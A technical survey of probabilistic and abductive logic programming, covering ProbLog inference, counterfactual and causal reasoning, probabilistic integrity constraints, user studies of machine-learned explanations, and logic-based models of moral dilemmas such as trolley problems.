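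According to the ProbLog paper, decision diagrams can handle tens of thousands of proofs, whereas an earlier system that corrected for overlaps by adding and subtracting combinations of proofs could manage about ten. Some languages instead require programmers to write programs whose proofs never overlap, but this rules out natural questions about networks, where routes usually share links. Even a network with a few dozen links can have a million routes between two points.

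For such cases ProbLog can compute bounds on the probability. The proofs found so far give a lower bound, and counting every unfinished proof as successful gives an upper bound. If ProbLog has found the direct link from c to d but only the first half of the detour, the bounds are 0.9 and 0.98. It then extends the unfinished proofs until the bounds are close enough.

Finding the best proof is easier than computing the probability of the query, because the search can drop any partial proof whose probability falls below that of the best one so far, and can ignore overlaps between proofs. But the best proof may account for little of the query's probability, so an honest report would give both numbers. For example, if a query has ten independent proofs with a probability of 0.1 each, the query has a probability of about 0.65.

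### Seeing and doing

Someone who asks for an explanation often wants to know what to change. As in the forest fire example, a program can show this only if its rules run from causes to effects. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* illustrates why with an example. The sky is cloudy with probability 0.5, clouds bring rain with probability 0.6, and a road gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. The probability of rain is therefore 0.3. Seeing that the road is wet raises the probability of rain to 0.79, but wetting the road with a hose leaves it at 0.3.

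When the road is observed to be wet, the program conditions on this by keeping only the worlds in which the road is wet and rescaling their probabilities. Making the road wet is an intervention, like switching off the lightning in the forest. The program then replaces the rules for the wet road with a fact, so the state of the road is no longer evidence about the weather.

"What if" questions about the past combine the two. Suppose Stromboli has erupted, and we ask whether it would have erupted without the east–west fault rupture. The program follows the same steps as for the forest fire, except that it conditions on the eruption instead of abducing a single background. Conditioning makes an energy release certain and both ruptures more probable. The probability that the volcano would still have erupted is 0.21 / 0.3276 = 0.64, whereas the same intervention before the eruption would have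 given only 0.21. Without the southwest–northeast rupture, the probability is 0.51, and without the energy release it is zero. These figures assign responsibility more directly than the best proof does, because they measure how much the eruption depended on each cause.

The usual way to answer counterfactual queries in ProbLog is to build a twin network, which contains one copy of the rules for what happened and another for what would have happened. The copies share the same chance events. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) avoids the duplication by rewriting the program. The method deletes the rules that produce the statement that the counterfactual changes, and replaces that statement with a fixed value wherever it appears as a condition in another rule. In tests on synthetic programs, this reduced inference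 time by about 35% compared with twin networks.

The saving comes from keeping only one copy of most statements, which also appears to limit which questions the method suits. In the question about Stromboli, the eruption is both the evidence and the outcome. It happened, and the question is whether it would have happened otherwise, so the program needs to represent two values of `eruption` at once. The method fits best when the evidence is something the change could not have affected, such as the patient's age in a question about a different treatment.

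### When the data do not fix the direction

A programmer who writes the rules can order them from cause to effect, but a system that learns its rules from data has only the probabilities, and several causal orders may fit them equally well. If patients who take a certain drug tend to have high blood pressure, the drug may raise blood pressure, high blood pressure may lead people to take the drug, or an illness may cause both. Programs based on these three explanations can reproduce the same data perfectly but make different predictions about what would happen if a doctor prescribed the drug.

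Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, work out when a learned program still gives a definite answer. They draw an arrow from each condition of a rule to its conclusion and ask whether any other set of arrows implies the same pattern of dependence and independence. In the chain from clouds to rain to a wet road, reversing both arrows gives the same pattern, in which clouds and a wet road are related but become independent once it is known whether it rained. Weather data alone therefore can't rule out that hosing the road would bring clouds.

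If an energy release and a rupture are generally independent but become dependent once an eruption has occurred, the arrows must point from these two causes to the eruption. Wurm and colleagues apply known rules to find all the arrows that the data determine in this way. If the rules determine every arrow in a program, any other program that fits the same probabilities under Wurm and colleagues' assumptions will predict the same effects of interventions.

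The assumptions exclude much ordinary logic programming. The program must have no cycles, and every independence in the data must follow from the arrows rather than from a coincidence in the probabilities. Rules that hold with certainty often violate the second condition, so Wurm and colleagues allow only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and confine knowledge that is certain, such as the rule "anyone in arrears is risky", to a background database. A company using a learned credit program should therefore not tell customers what would happen if they changed something unless it has checked the causal order or has outside knowledge of it.

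### Rules that form a loop

Loops through negation can cause problems even when the direction of every rule is correct. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* gives the example of Anna and Kilian, who are at home when the doorbell rings. Anna hears it with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each answers the door if the other does not. If both hear the bell, the program has two solutions, like the program about the donkey and its owner. A common semantics divides the probability of this case equally between the two solutions. Anna then answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, where 1/6 is the probability that only she hears the bell.

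Now suppose that two children are at the door, and that if Anna answers she gives them a bar of chocolate, which one of them eats. When both adults hear the bell, there are three solutions: Kilian answers, Anna answers and the first child eats the chocolate, or Anna answers and the second child does. Dividing the probability equally among them gives Anna two thirds of it instead of half, so her overall probability of answering the door rises to 1/2. If one child decides in advance not to eat any chocolate, her probability drops back to 5/12.

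The paper repairs this by settling causes before their effects, so Anna's probability is 5/12 whatever happens to the chocolate. It also proves that the repair is unnecessary for stratified programs, in which no chain of rules makes a statement depend on its own negation. The Stromboli program is stratified. Cozman and Mauá examine another response, which leaves the probability undivided. The program then gives a range of 1/6 to 2/3 for the probability that Anna answers the door. This range is wide, but it accurately describes what the rules imply, and the chocolate doesn't change it.

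*CP-logic* (2009) had already addressed how to explain the meaning of probabilistic rules to someone who is not a logician. It reads each rule as a causal law under which one event brings about another with some probability. Events then happen one after the other, so this reading gives no meaning to the doorbell program, in which nothing determines whether Anna or Kilian reacts first. When a customer or a court has to understand the explanation, rejecting such a program may be better than choosing a convention for dividing the probability.

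### Choosing assumptions by probability

The abductive programs described earlier often returned several hypotheses and had no basis for choosing between them. David Poole addressed this in 1993 with probabilistic Horn abduction, which gives each possible assumption a probability. According to *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework*, Sato's 1995 semantics used the same kind of program but dropped some of Poole's restrictions. ProbLog continues this line of work. If its probabilistic facts are treated as abducibles, the best proof of a query is also the most probable set of assumptions that entails it.

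Azzolini and colleagues separate chance from assumption. Their programs contain uncertain facts and rules with probabilities, and also abducibles without any. A probabilistic abductive logic program is a triple (T, IC, A), with a probabilistic logic program T in place of the ordinary one. For a query q, the task is to find the set Δ of abducibles that maximizes

P(q, IC | Δ),

the probability that the query is true and the program breaks no constraint, given the assumptions in Δ. If several sets reach the maximum, the system discards any that contains a smaller one.

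In the Stromboli example, the fault ruptures can serve as the abducibles. The probability of an eruption is 0.588 if both faults rupture, 0.42 if only one does, and zero if neither does, so the system returns both ruptures together as the explanation. If a constraint allows only one fault to rupture at a time, the two single ruptures tie at 0.42 and the system returns them as alternative explanations.

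This criterion measures how well the assumptions would explain the eruption, not how plausible they are. In a program without constraints or negation, adding an assumption can never lower the score, so the system will make every assumption that raises it. If someone added a meteorite strike to the abducibles, with a rule that a strike always causes an eruption, the system would choose the strike because it gives the eruption a probability of 1. For the score to reflect how rare a cause is, the programmer has to include that information in the program.

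### Constraints that may not hold

One way to do so is with a probabilistic integrity constraint, which applies in some worlds and not in others. Azzolini and colleagues demonstrate it with a program that amounts to five lines:

```
a :- b, c.
a :- d, e.
b:0.3.
d:0.6.
p :- c, e.
```

The abducibles are `c` and `e`. The last line is a constraint against assuming both, and it is present with probability p. For example, `a` could mean that a patient recovers, `c` and `e` that the patient takes the first and second of two drugs, respectively, and `b` and `d` that the patient responds to them. The constraint is then that the two drugs must not be combined.

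Assuming only `c` gives a score of 0.3, and assuming only `e` gives 0.6. With both, the patient recovers unless neither drug works, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. But this counts only in worlds where the constraint is absent, so the score is 0.72(1 − p). The combination wins as long as 0.72(1 − p) > 0.6, that is, if p is below 1/6:

| Probability of the constraint | Score of {c, e} | Score of {e} | Answer |
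|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.6 | {c, e} |
| 0.1 | 0.648 | 0.6 | {c, e} |
| 1/6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | {e}, because it is smaller |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.6 | {e} |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | {e} |

The number p is the degree of belief that the constraint holds, not a measure of how bad it would be to break it. If a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the two drugs interact, the program recommends combining them whether the interaction would cause a rash or kill the patient, because in both cases it only counts the affected worlds as failures. A trivial rule that certainly applies has p = 1 and forbids the combination outright. A programmer who wrote 0.1 for a minor rule and 0.9 for a serious one would therefore be misusing p. The penalties of weak constraints in answer set programming are closer to a measure of severity.

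The program's recommendation also changes abruptly, from both drugs at p = 0.16 to only one at p = 0.17, although the two options have almost equal scores on either side of the threshold. Few people could defend an estimate of this kind to two decimal places, so it would be useful to report the runner-up and its score to show how fragile the choice is.

### A murder and a power cut

Bellodi, Gavanelli and colleagues (2021), in *Nonground Abductive Logic Programming with Probabilistic Integrity Constraints*, extend this approach to assumptions about unknown individuals. Their main example comes from an Italian murder case. A woman died in the house she shared with her husband, a pillow stained with her blood was found in a second house hundreds of kilometres away, and the husband had the keys to both. The program searches for someone who entered both houses and killed the woman. A constraint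 requires anyone who enters a house to have its keys, and it holds with probability 0.7 because people sometimes break in.

The program returns two answers. An unknown person without keys could be the killer only if the constraint fails for both houses, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The program assigns the remaining 0.91 to the husband, which Bellodi and colleagues read as a 91% chance that he was the killer.

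The number does not support that reading, because it is the probability that the key rule holds for at least one of the houses, which would exclude a stranger without keys. The program contains nothing about motive, opportunity or how often husbands and strangers commit such crimes. It also treats the two entries as independent, although a burglar who can get into one house can probably get into another. If the rule held for both houses or for neither, the stranger's probability would be 0.3. The rule's probability of 0.7 is only illustrative, and Bellodi and colleagues calculate that the stranger becomes the more likely culprit if it drops below about 0.293. They acknowledge that the example simplifies the evidence, but it shows how easily confidence in a constraint can be mistaken for confidence in a conclusion.

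Their second example is more suitable. A power plant supplies five villages through nine wires, and the plant and each wire fail with probability 0.1. Bellodi and colleagues give an assumption a probability by writing a constraint that forbids it with the complementary probability. In 90% of worlds, therefore, a constraint rules out the assumption that a given wire is down. The same method could give the meteorite on Stromboli a realistic probability.

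If all five villages lose power, the two most probable explanations are a failure of the plant and a failure of the first wire, which carries the whole supply. Each has a probability of 0.1. Together they account for 0.19 of the 0.1997 probability that no village has power, or 95%, and the many other combinations of broken wires account for the rest. The program ranks the two main causes equally. An engineer can check both, so reporting both is more useful than picking one arbitrarily.

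In all these examples, the observation is a single event. *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* extends abduction to observed frequencies. In its example, the incomplete weather records of a town show that at least 20% of days were both cold and rainy. The other known facts are that sunny, warm days were half as common as days that were cold or rainy, that cold days were one and a half times as common as warm ones, and that there were fewer sunny days than rainy ones. An explanation is now a statement about probabilities, such as that 40% of days were warm and 30% were both sunny and warm. In that case, 60% of days were cold and 60% were cold or rainy, so every rainy day was also cold. Since there were more rainy days than sunny ones, more than 30% of days were both rainy and cold, which accounts for the observed frequency. An explanation of this kind would suit a regulator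 who asks why a lender refuses a third of its applicants, rather than a customer who asks why their own application was refused.

### How far the computation scales

Abduction makes the decision diagrams harder to use. An abductive hypothesis has to be the same in every world, so the system must choose the assumptions before it averages over the chance events. Azzolini and colleagues therefore rearrange the diagram so that all questions about abducibles come first. The algorithm takes the better of the two branches at those questions and, as before, the weighted average at questions about chance.

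In the drug example without the constraint, the algorithm first considers the case with `c`. Adding `e` raises the score from 0.3 to 0.72, so it keeps `e`. In the case without `c`, adding `e` raises the score from zero to 0.6. The first case scores higher, so the answer is `{c, e}`. Reordering the questions took negligible time in the reported tests, although a different order can make a diagram much larger.

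They measured run times on five families of synthetic programs. In one family, where the rules have more and more possible outcomes, programs with up to 12 abducibles took less than a second, and the time grew exponentially from 13 onwards. In another, where the rules have more and more negated conditions, the exponential growth began at 15. Adding constraints made these two families slightly slower.

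Running time increased most sharply on complete graphs, in which every pair of points has a possible link and each link is an abducible. The task was to choose the links that make a connection between two points most probable. The program took negligible time with six points and 46 seconds with seven, or 18 seconds when constraints ruled out some of the routes. With eight points, and thus 28 abducibles, it was still running when it reached the eight-hour limit.

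Difficulty depends on more than the number of abducibles. In the same study, the system handled sparse graphs of up to 100 points, which have nearly 200 abducibles but far fewer routes between any two points than dense graphs have. An abductive program for a real decision could therefore be feasible if most of its rules have little connection to one another. Azzolini and colleagues suggested approximate inference for larger problems but had not yet tried it.

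Bellodi and colleagues reached a similar limit with a different algorithm, which tracks the possible combinations of constraints. Each step up in the size of their test program roughly tripled the number of worlds. A query took 22 seconds with 39,365 worlds and five and a half minutes with 354,293. At just over a million worlds, the program ran out of memory, even with 100 gigabytes available.

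## Whether people understand these explanations

A system may compute an explanation that people cannot follow. In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning systems, the highest of which addresses this problem. A weak learner predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form, as every ILP system does. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better at the task than they would by studying the training data alone.

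In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran the first test of the ultra-strong standard. They disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry, with invented names in place of the family members and "exothermic" in place of "grandparent". The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates who knew Prolog. Of the 22 who first tried to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After seeing the four rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned, they averaged 5.24.

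Practice with the questions could explain some of that gain, but probably not most of it. A second group of 21 students, who saw the rules without attempting the problem first, scored 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. The experiment is good evidence that people can apply rules they could not have discovered. But a Prolog course teaches students to apply this kind of rule, so the result is weak evidence about whether a customer who has never seen one could do the same.

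### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that the same set of learned rules could both help and harm. They used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players claim territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves. For example, to win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's territories in a winning line whose third territory is free.

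The main comparison involved 58 people from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with middling scores on an initial test of 15 positions. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the learned rules. On a second test, those who had seen explanations did better than the others at winning in two moves (p = 0.028). The explanations made no difference to winning in one move, and scores for winning in three fell among the people who had seen them (p = 0.005).

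Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which sets two conditions for an explanation to help. The first is that the rules must be simple enough to learn. They assume that people learn by searching through possible programs, and that an explanation does harm if there are too many to search. With m rule templates, p predicates and at most j conditions per rule, there are up to

mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

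programs of n rules. In the Island Game m is 4 and p and j are both 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number by 32. From the participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the paper estimates that people from Mechanical Turk could manage two rules, which gives about a thousand programs, and that university students could manage four, which gives about a million. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which gives 34 billion. Someone who picks up only part of it may play worse than before.

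The second condition is that applying the rules must take less mental effort than solving the problem without them. The paper estimates this effort by counting the symbols a person would have to track at each step. Counting pairs is a shortcut because the player no longer has to think through the opponent's replies. Winning in one move needs no shortcut, which would explain why the explanations did not help with that task.

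The account fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from the same experiment, so it has not been tested on new data. It is also unclear why the number of possible programs should matter to people who have been shown the right one. Seven rules may just be too many to remember. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which the paper attributes to adults already knowing the game and school pupils being overwhelmed by the information. The evidence of harm is therefore a single result from a small experiment, but it is enough to refute the assumption that showing people correct rules can only help.

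Two later experiments found no overall benefit from explanations. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), participants used a balance to sort fruit by weight. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort a whole row, and others learned the skills in the opposite order. Half of each group received explanations of merging based on learned rules. Among the 79 people in the analysis, those who learned merging first were better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on either skill.

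Even the effect of order has another possible cause. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had practised sorting more recently, which the paper acknowledges may have helped them. The paper also reports that explanations changed how people sorted. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and received explanations, the number who at some point used a method like quicksort, an efficient sorting algorithm, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. But the paper reports the most striking changes from a search for several algorithms in every group, so some of them could be due to chance.

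In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write the explanations. An ILP system learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to ruling out half of the possible locations. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short ones written by experts. All then chose tests for circuits, for water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups on any task.

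Among the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations seemed to help on circuits, by about one standard deviation compared with learning alone, but the language models' explanations did not. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. Newer models may also write better explanations than those tested, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A more lasting lesson is that language models' ratings of explanations may not predict whether people learn from them. Language models acting as judges had preferred the model-written explanations to the hand-written templates of the two earlier studies, yet people learned no more from the model-written ones than from practice alone.

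### Readers of justification trees

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested xclingo justification trees that had been turned into indented English. Their 99 participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new specimens without explanations. One group received the full explanations. For the other groups, the experimenters merged details that led to the same conclusion (such as "water or mud"), removed irrelevant details, or did both.

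People who saw explanations with merged details classified more specimens correctly than people who saw the full explanations (p = 0.009), as did people whose explanations had both changes (p = 0.016). This second group also answered faster. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy or speed, but that group had only 15 people. None of the changes affected how confident people felt.

The experiment shows that some trees are better than others, but it can't show whether a tree is better than no tree, because every group received explanations. Saribatur and colleagues also avoided negation as failure in their rules, because xclingo does not explain conditions with `not`. Participants therefore never had to interpret a line beginning "there is no evidence that", which may be the hardest part of a tree to understand.

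Shortening a tree can also make it less faithful. Saribatur and colleagues count a detail as irrelevant if, for a chosen set of cases, the program gives equivalent answers without it. In their example, a flower has a scent if it is spiky, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. If every flower in the set is spiky, they can drop that condition. A reader who later sees a flower without spikes that meets the other two conditions would wrongly expect it to have a scent. A lender that shortened its explanations this way would have to check that the set covered every applicant who might rely on them.

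### Contrastive explanations, sufficient reasons and probabilities

The evidence on contrastive explanations depends on what the experimenters measured. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which people given contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people told only why it had acted, but were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. In an older experiment by Lim and colleagues, which Muggleton and colleagues summarise, people understood a system better when told why it did something than when told why it did not do something else. Contrastive explanations may therefore be more suitable for disputes about responsibility than for general introductions to a system.

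Other researchers ask people for their opinions of explanations. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people ranked causal and counterfactual explanations of smart home devices by preference. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactual explanations for qualities such as plausibility and understandability. These opinions can reveal wording that people dislike, but *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* points out that people sometimes prefer the less effective explanation.

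No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand the AXps and CXps that solvers compute. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) mentions the common criticism that such reasons can become too large to comprehend. In the justification-tree experiment, simplifying the explanations helped even though the specimens had only six relevant attributes. The average AXp for the boosted trees described earlier had nine features. An experiment should also check whether readers mistake a sufficient reason for a necessary one. An applicant who hears that a steady income and no arrears were enough for approval might conclude that losing the income would lead to refusal, even though a guarantor would also have been enough.

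It is unclear whether anyone has tested how people interpret a probability attached to a proof, or how often they mistake it for the probability of the conclusion.

### What makes rules readable

Dyoub and colleagues called logic rules easily comprehensible, but the experiments suggest that this depends on the rules and the reader. In another of their experiments, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students with some training in Prolog the definitions of four family relations without saying what they were. Each student saw two of the definitions with an extra predicate that meant "parent" but had a meaningless name, and answered seven questions about each relation:

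| Relation | Rules without the extra predicate | Rules with it | Students who identified the relation | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 4.2 |

Students did best on great-grandparent, which had the longest definition, and worst on ancestor, whose definition is recursive (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), so length alone does not explain these scores. Everyone saw the relations in the same order, so practice may have raised the third score and fatigue may have lowered the fourth. The extra predicate cut the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but scores improved only marginally (p = 0.09), and only for students who saw meaningless names throughout and had not been asked to identify the relation first.

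Vocabulary mattered more. Familiar names such as `father` made the programs easier to understand, and students who identified a relation answered more questions about it correctly. For the ancestor relation, they scored 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who misidentified it. Muggleton and colleagues point out that this may be because answering the questions helped students recognise the relation. Asking students to identify the relation before they answered did not help.

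The layout of rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues describe a comparison by Huysmans and colleagues in which people worked more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules. In another comparison, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a category three times as accurately from a set of independent rules as from a decision list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Rules with exceptions may be hard to understand for the same reason, because readers also have to keep track of which other rules do not apply.

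The noughts and crosses trials suggest that whether an explanation has any effect can depend on what the reader already knows. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that a system should model what its reader knows and adapt its teaching to that. A lender, for example, could give a customer, a loan officer and a regulator different explanations of the same derivation, and test each one on the people who will use it.

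### Doing the task and understanding the system

People may get better at a task without understanding the system that taught them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) distinguishes three things that user studies typically measure: how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust the system, and how well they say they understand it. It cites a survey that found these measures often give conflicting results.

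The ultra-strong tests measure how well people perform the task, so an answer counts as correct if it is true of the task, whatever the system would have answered. When the learned rules are right, a person who applies them correctly both gets the right answer and predicts the system's. But suppose a credit program treats everyone in arrears as risky, when most of them actually repay. A loan officer who understands this rule can predict every refusal it causes, yet may become worse at judging who will repay. The explanation would then fail by Michie's standard, even though it explained the program well.

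Asking people to predict what the system will do is a more direct measure of understanding. In *CoAX* (2026), 335 participants predicted an AI's decisions, some with scores showing how much each feature mattered and some without. The same method would work for learned rules and justification trees. Cases in which the system is wrong would be the most informative, because a person who knows only the right answer will mispredict the system's. A refused customer also needs to notice when the program relied on a false fact about them. The experiments on learned rules and justification trees did not test this, because they gave participants only correct facts.

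## Ethical constraints written as abductive programs

Integrity constraints in a diagnostic program should rule out only what cannot happen, but a program that chooses actions can also use them to rule out what ought not to happen. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the available actions as abducibles in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. The program assumes actions that would reach a goal, just as a diagnostic program assumes causes that would explain an observation. An integrity constraint removes the forbidden actions, and a preference then ranks the rest by their consequences.

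Their examples come from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments begun by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. In the Bystander case, Hank can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the Footbridge case, Ian can stop the trolley by shoving a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Either action would save five people and kill one, but in surveys of varied populations, most people accept the first and reject the second.

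The doctrine of double effect offers a reason for the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Hank would save the five even if the man were not on the side track, but Ian needs the man's body to stop the trolley.

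### Constraints before preferences

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a separate program for each case and ran them on ACORDA, a system that abduces possible decisions and works out their consequences. Shortened and put together, the rules for Hank and Ian look like this:

```
end(die(5)) :- watch.

redirect :- throw_switch.
kill(1) :- redirect, side_track(X), human(X).
end(save, not_intended(N)) :- redirect, kill(N).

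on_track(X) :- shove(X).
kill(1) :- on_track(X), human(X).
end(save, intended(N)) :- on_track(X), heavy(X), human(X), kill(N).

:- end(save, intended(N)).
```

The first line applies to both men, the next three to Hank and the three after that to Ian. The last line is the integrity constraint, which forbids saving the five by an intended killing. The program first abduces every available decision and then filters them in two stages:

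| Case | Decisions and deaths | Left by the constraint | Chosen by the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Watch (5), throw the switch (1) | Both | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge | Watch (5), shove the man (1) | Watch | Watch |
| Footbridge with a heavy rock also in reach | Watch (5), shove the man (1), shove the rock (0) | Watch, shove the rock | Shove the rock |

The program has to apply the constraint before it counts deaths. Otherwise, it would choose to shove the man in the ordinary Footbridge case, the constraint would reject that choice, and no decision would remain. With this order, no number of lives saved can make up for an intended killing. Pereira and Saptawijaya later compared the two stages to a psychological theory in which a quick emotional reaction against using people competes with a slower calculation of the greater good.

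A constraint can also make the goal unreachable. In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a robot that must rescue a princess by fighting one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. The robot's rule is to fight only if it is likely to survive, so it picks the ninja. The princess then forbids it to kill humans. This leaves no solution, and the robot can explain that her rule conflicts with its own. When she adds a rule that it must save her whatever the risk to itself, it fights the spider and loses. The new rule can be added without rewriting the earlier ones, but the program has no way to assess whether to accept it.

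Preferences need as much care as constraints. In *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira give the five people in the Bystander case some chance of escaping. Each person gets help with probability 0.6, and dies with probability 0.4 if helped and 1 if not. The probability that all five die is therefore 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get 0.54. Since this is less than the one death that the switch would cause, it recommends watching rather than throwing the switch.

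But the calculation leaves out all outcomes in which one to four people die. Each person has a 0.64 probability of dying, so watching would lead to 3.2 deaths on average, and a program meant to serve the greater good should throw the switch. A reader can find this mistake because the preference is written down, but nothing in the program would reveal it.

### Testing whether a harm is a means

In the ACORDA programs, the programmer labelled Ian's killing `intended` in one rule and Hank's `not_intended` in another, so the constraint only enforces a judgement that someone had already made. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, acknowledge that such a constraint works only if the programmer represents the case in enough detail. Their later system, QUALM, derives the distinction with the counterfactual procedure from the forest fire example. If the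 goal would not have been reached without the harm, the harm was a means and the action is forbidden. Otherwise the harm was a side effect.

A terror bomber tries to end a war by killing civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, while a tactical bomber tries to end it by destroying a military target, which kills the same number of civilians nearby. QUALM removes the civilian deaths from each case, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the war still ends. The test forbids terror bombing because the war would continue without the deaths, since nothing else would frighten the enemy. It permits tactical bombing because the war would still end. Neither program contains a label for intention.

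The verdict can change with what the agent knows. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a foggy day on which the side track looks straight but in fact loops back towards the five people. A simplified version of their program is:

```
side_run :- divert.
hit :- side_run, man_on_side_track.
saved :- straight, side_run.
saved :- loop, hit, man_is_heavy.
straight :- foggy.
loop :- not foggy.
foggy.
man_on_side_track.
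man_is_heavy.
```

The only abducible is `divert`, and the goal is `saved`. In the fog, the program assumes the track is straight and abduces `divert`. It tests this decision by switching off `hit`. The third line still derives `saved`, so hitting the man is a side effect and diverting the trolley is permissible. The agent can explain that it would have saved the five even if the side track had been empty.

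Then the fog clears, and an update makes `foggy` false. The track now loops, so only the fourth rule can derive `saved`, and it requires the trolley to hit the man. When the program switches off `hit` again, the five die. The man's body was therefore the means of saving them, so the same act is now impermissible.

The agent can still defend its decision by explaining that diverting was permissible given the information it had at the time, that the five would have died if it had done nothing, and that it would not have diverted the trolley if that information had included the loop. This is a better explanation than a bare verdict because it separates whether the agent chose badly from whether the act was wrong.

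Taken literally, though, the program implies that fog straightens the track, because it uses one set of facts for both the world and the agent's beliefs about it. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) separates the two by representing agents' beliefs about facts and norms explicitly. An agent looks for the decision with the smallest weighted total of norm violations, either according to its beliefs or according to the actual facts. The paper gives conditions under which the two coincide, which they would not on the foggy track.

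### Triple effect

Many philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley even onto a looped track. Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to account for this. It forbids acting in order that a harm will occur, but can allow acting because the harm will occur. In the Loop case, the agent diverts the trolley because the man on the track will stop it, but did nothing to put him there.

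QUALM captures this with a second counterfactual: if nobody had pushed the man onto the side track, the trolley would not have hit him. This is false in the Loop case, because the man was already there. It is true in a variant called Loop-Push, where the side track starts empty and the agent has to push the man onto it from a bridge.

| Case | Is hitting the man needed to save the five? | Did the agent put him there? | Double effect | Triple effect |
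|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | No | No | Permits | Permits |
| Loop | Yes | No | Forbids | Permits |
| Loop-Push | Yes | Yes | Forbids | Forbids |

Once the fog has cleared, the agent can therefore also defend itself by admitting that it used the man as a means and citing triple effect as a justified exception.

Another of Saptawijaya and Pereira's examples shows how fragile such defences are. The man on the looping track is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent also pushes a heavy cart onto the track. The agent then learns that a heavy man was inside the cart. Saptawijaya and Pereira conclude that hitting this man was necessary to save the five, but triple effect excuses the agent because it pushed the cart and not the man.

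By their own rules, however, the cart alone is heavy enough to stop the trolley, which is why the plan worked before the agent knew about the man. Double effect should therefore already permit the push. The excuse also doesn't depend on what the agent knew, so an agent that had watched the man climb into the cart could use it too.

### A verdict on an unseen act

The earlier examples specify what the agent did, but Han and colleagues also model a jury that has to infer it. A man has died on the side track and Ian was on the bridge, but nobody saw what happened. The jury has to decide whether Ian shoved the man intentionally, which would violate double effect. The program's abducibles are the two verdicts. It can abduce "guilty beyond reasonable doubt" only if the probability of an intentional shove is above 0.95, and "not guilty" only if that probability is below 0.6. Between these limits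 it gives no verdict.

Two pieces of evidence affect the probability: whether Ian was running and whether the bridge was slippery. Either would make an accidental collision more likely, and each has a prior probability of 0.4. The program's inputs give these results:

| Evidence | Probability of an intentional shove | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was dry | 0.80 | None |
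| The bridge was dry and Ian was not running | 0.97 | Guilty |
| The bridge was slippery and Ian was not running | 0.45 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was slippery | 0.29 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was slippery and Ian was running | 0.05 | Not guilty |

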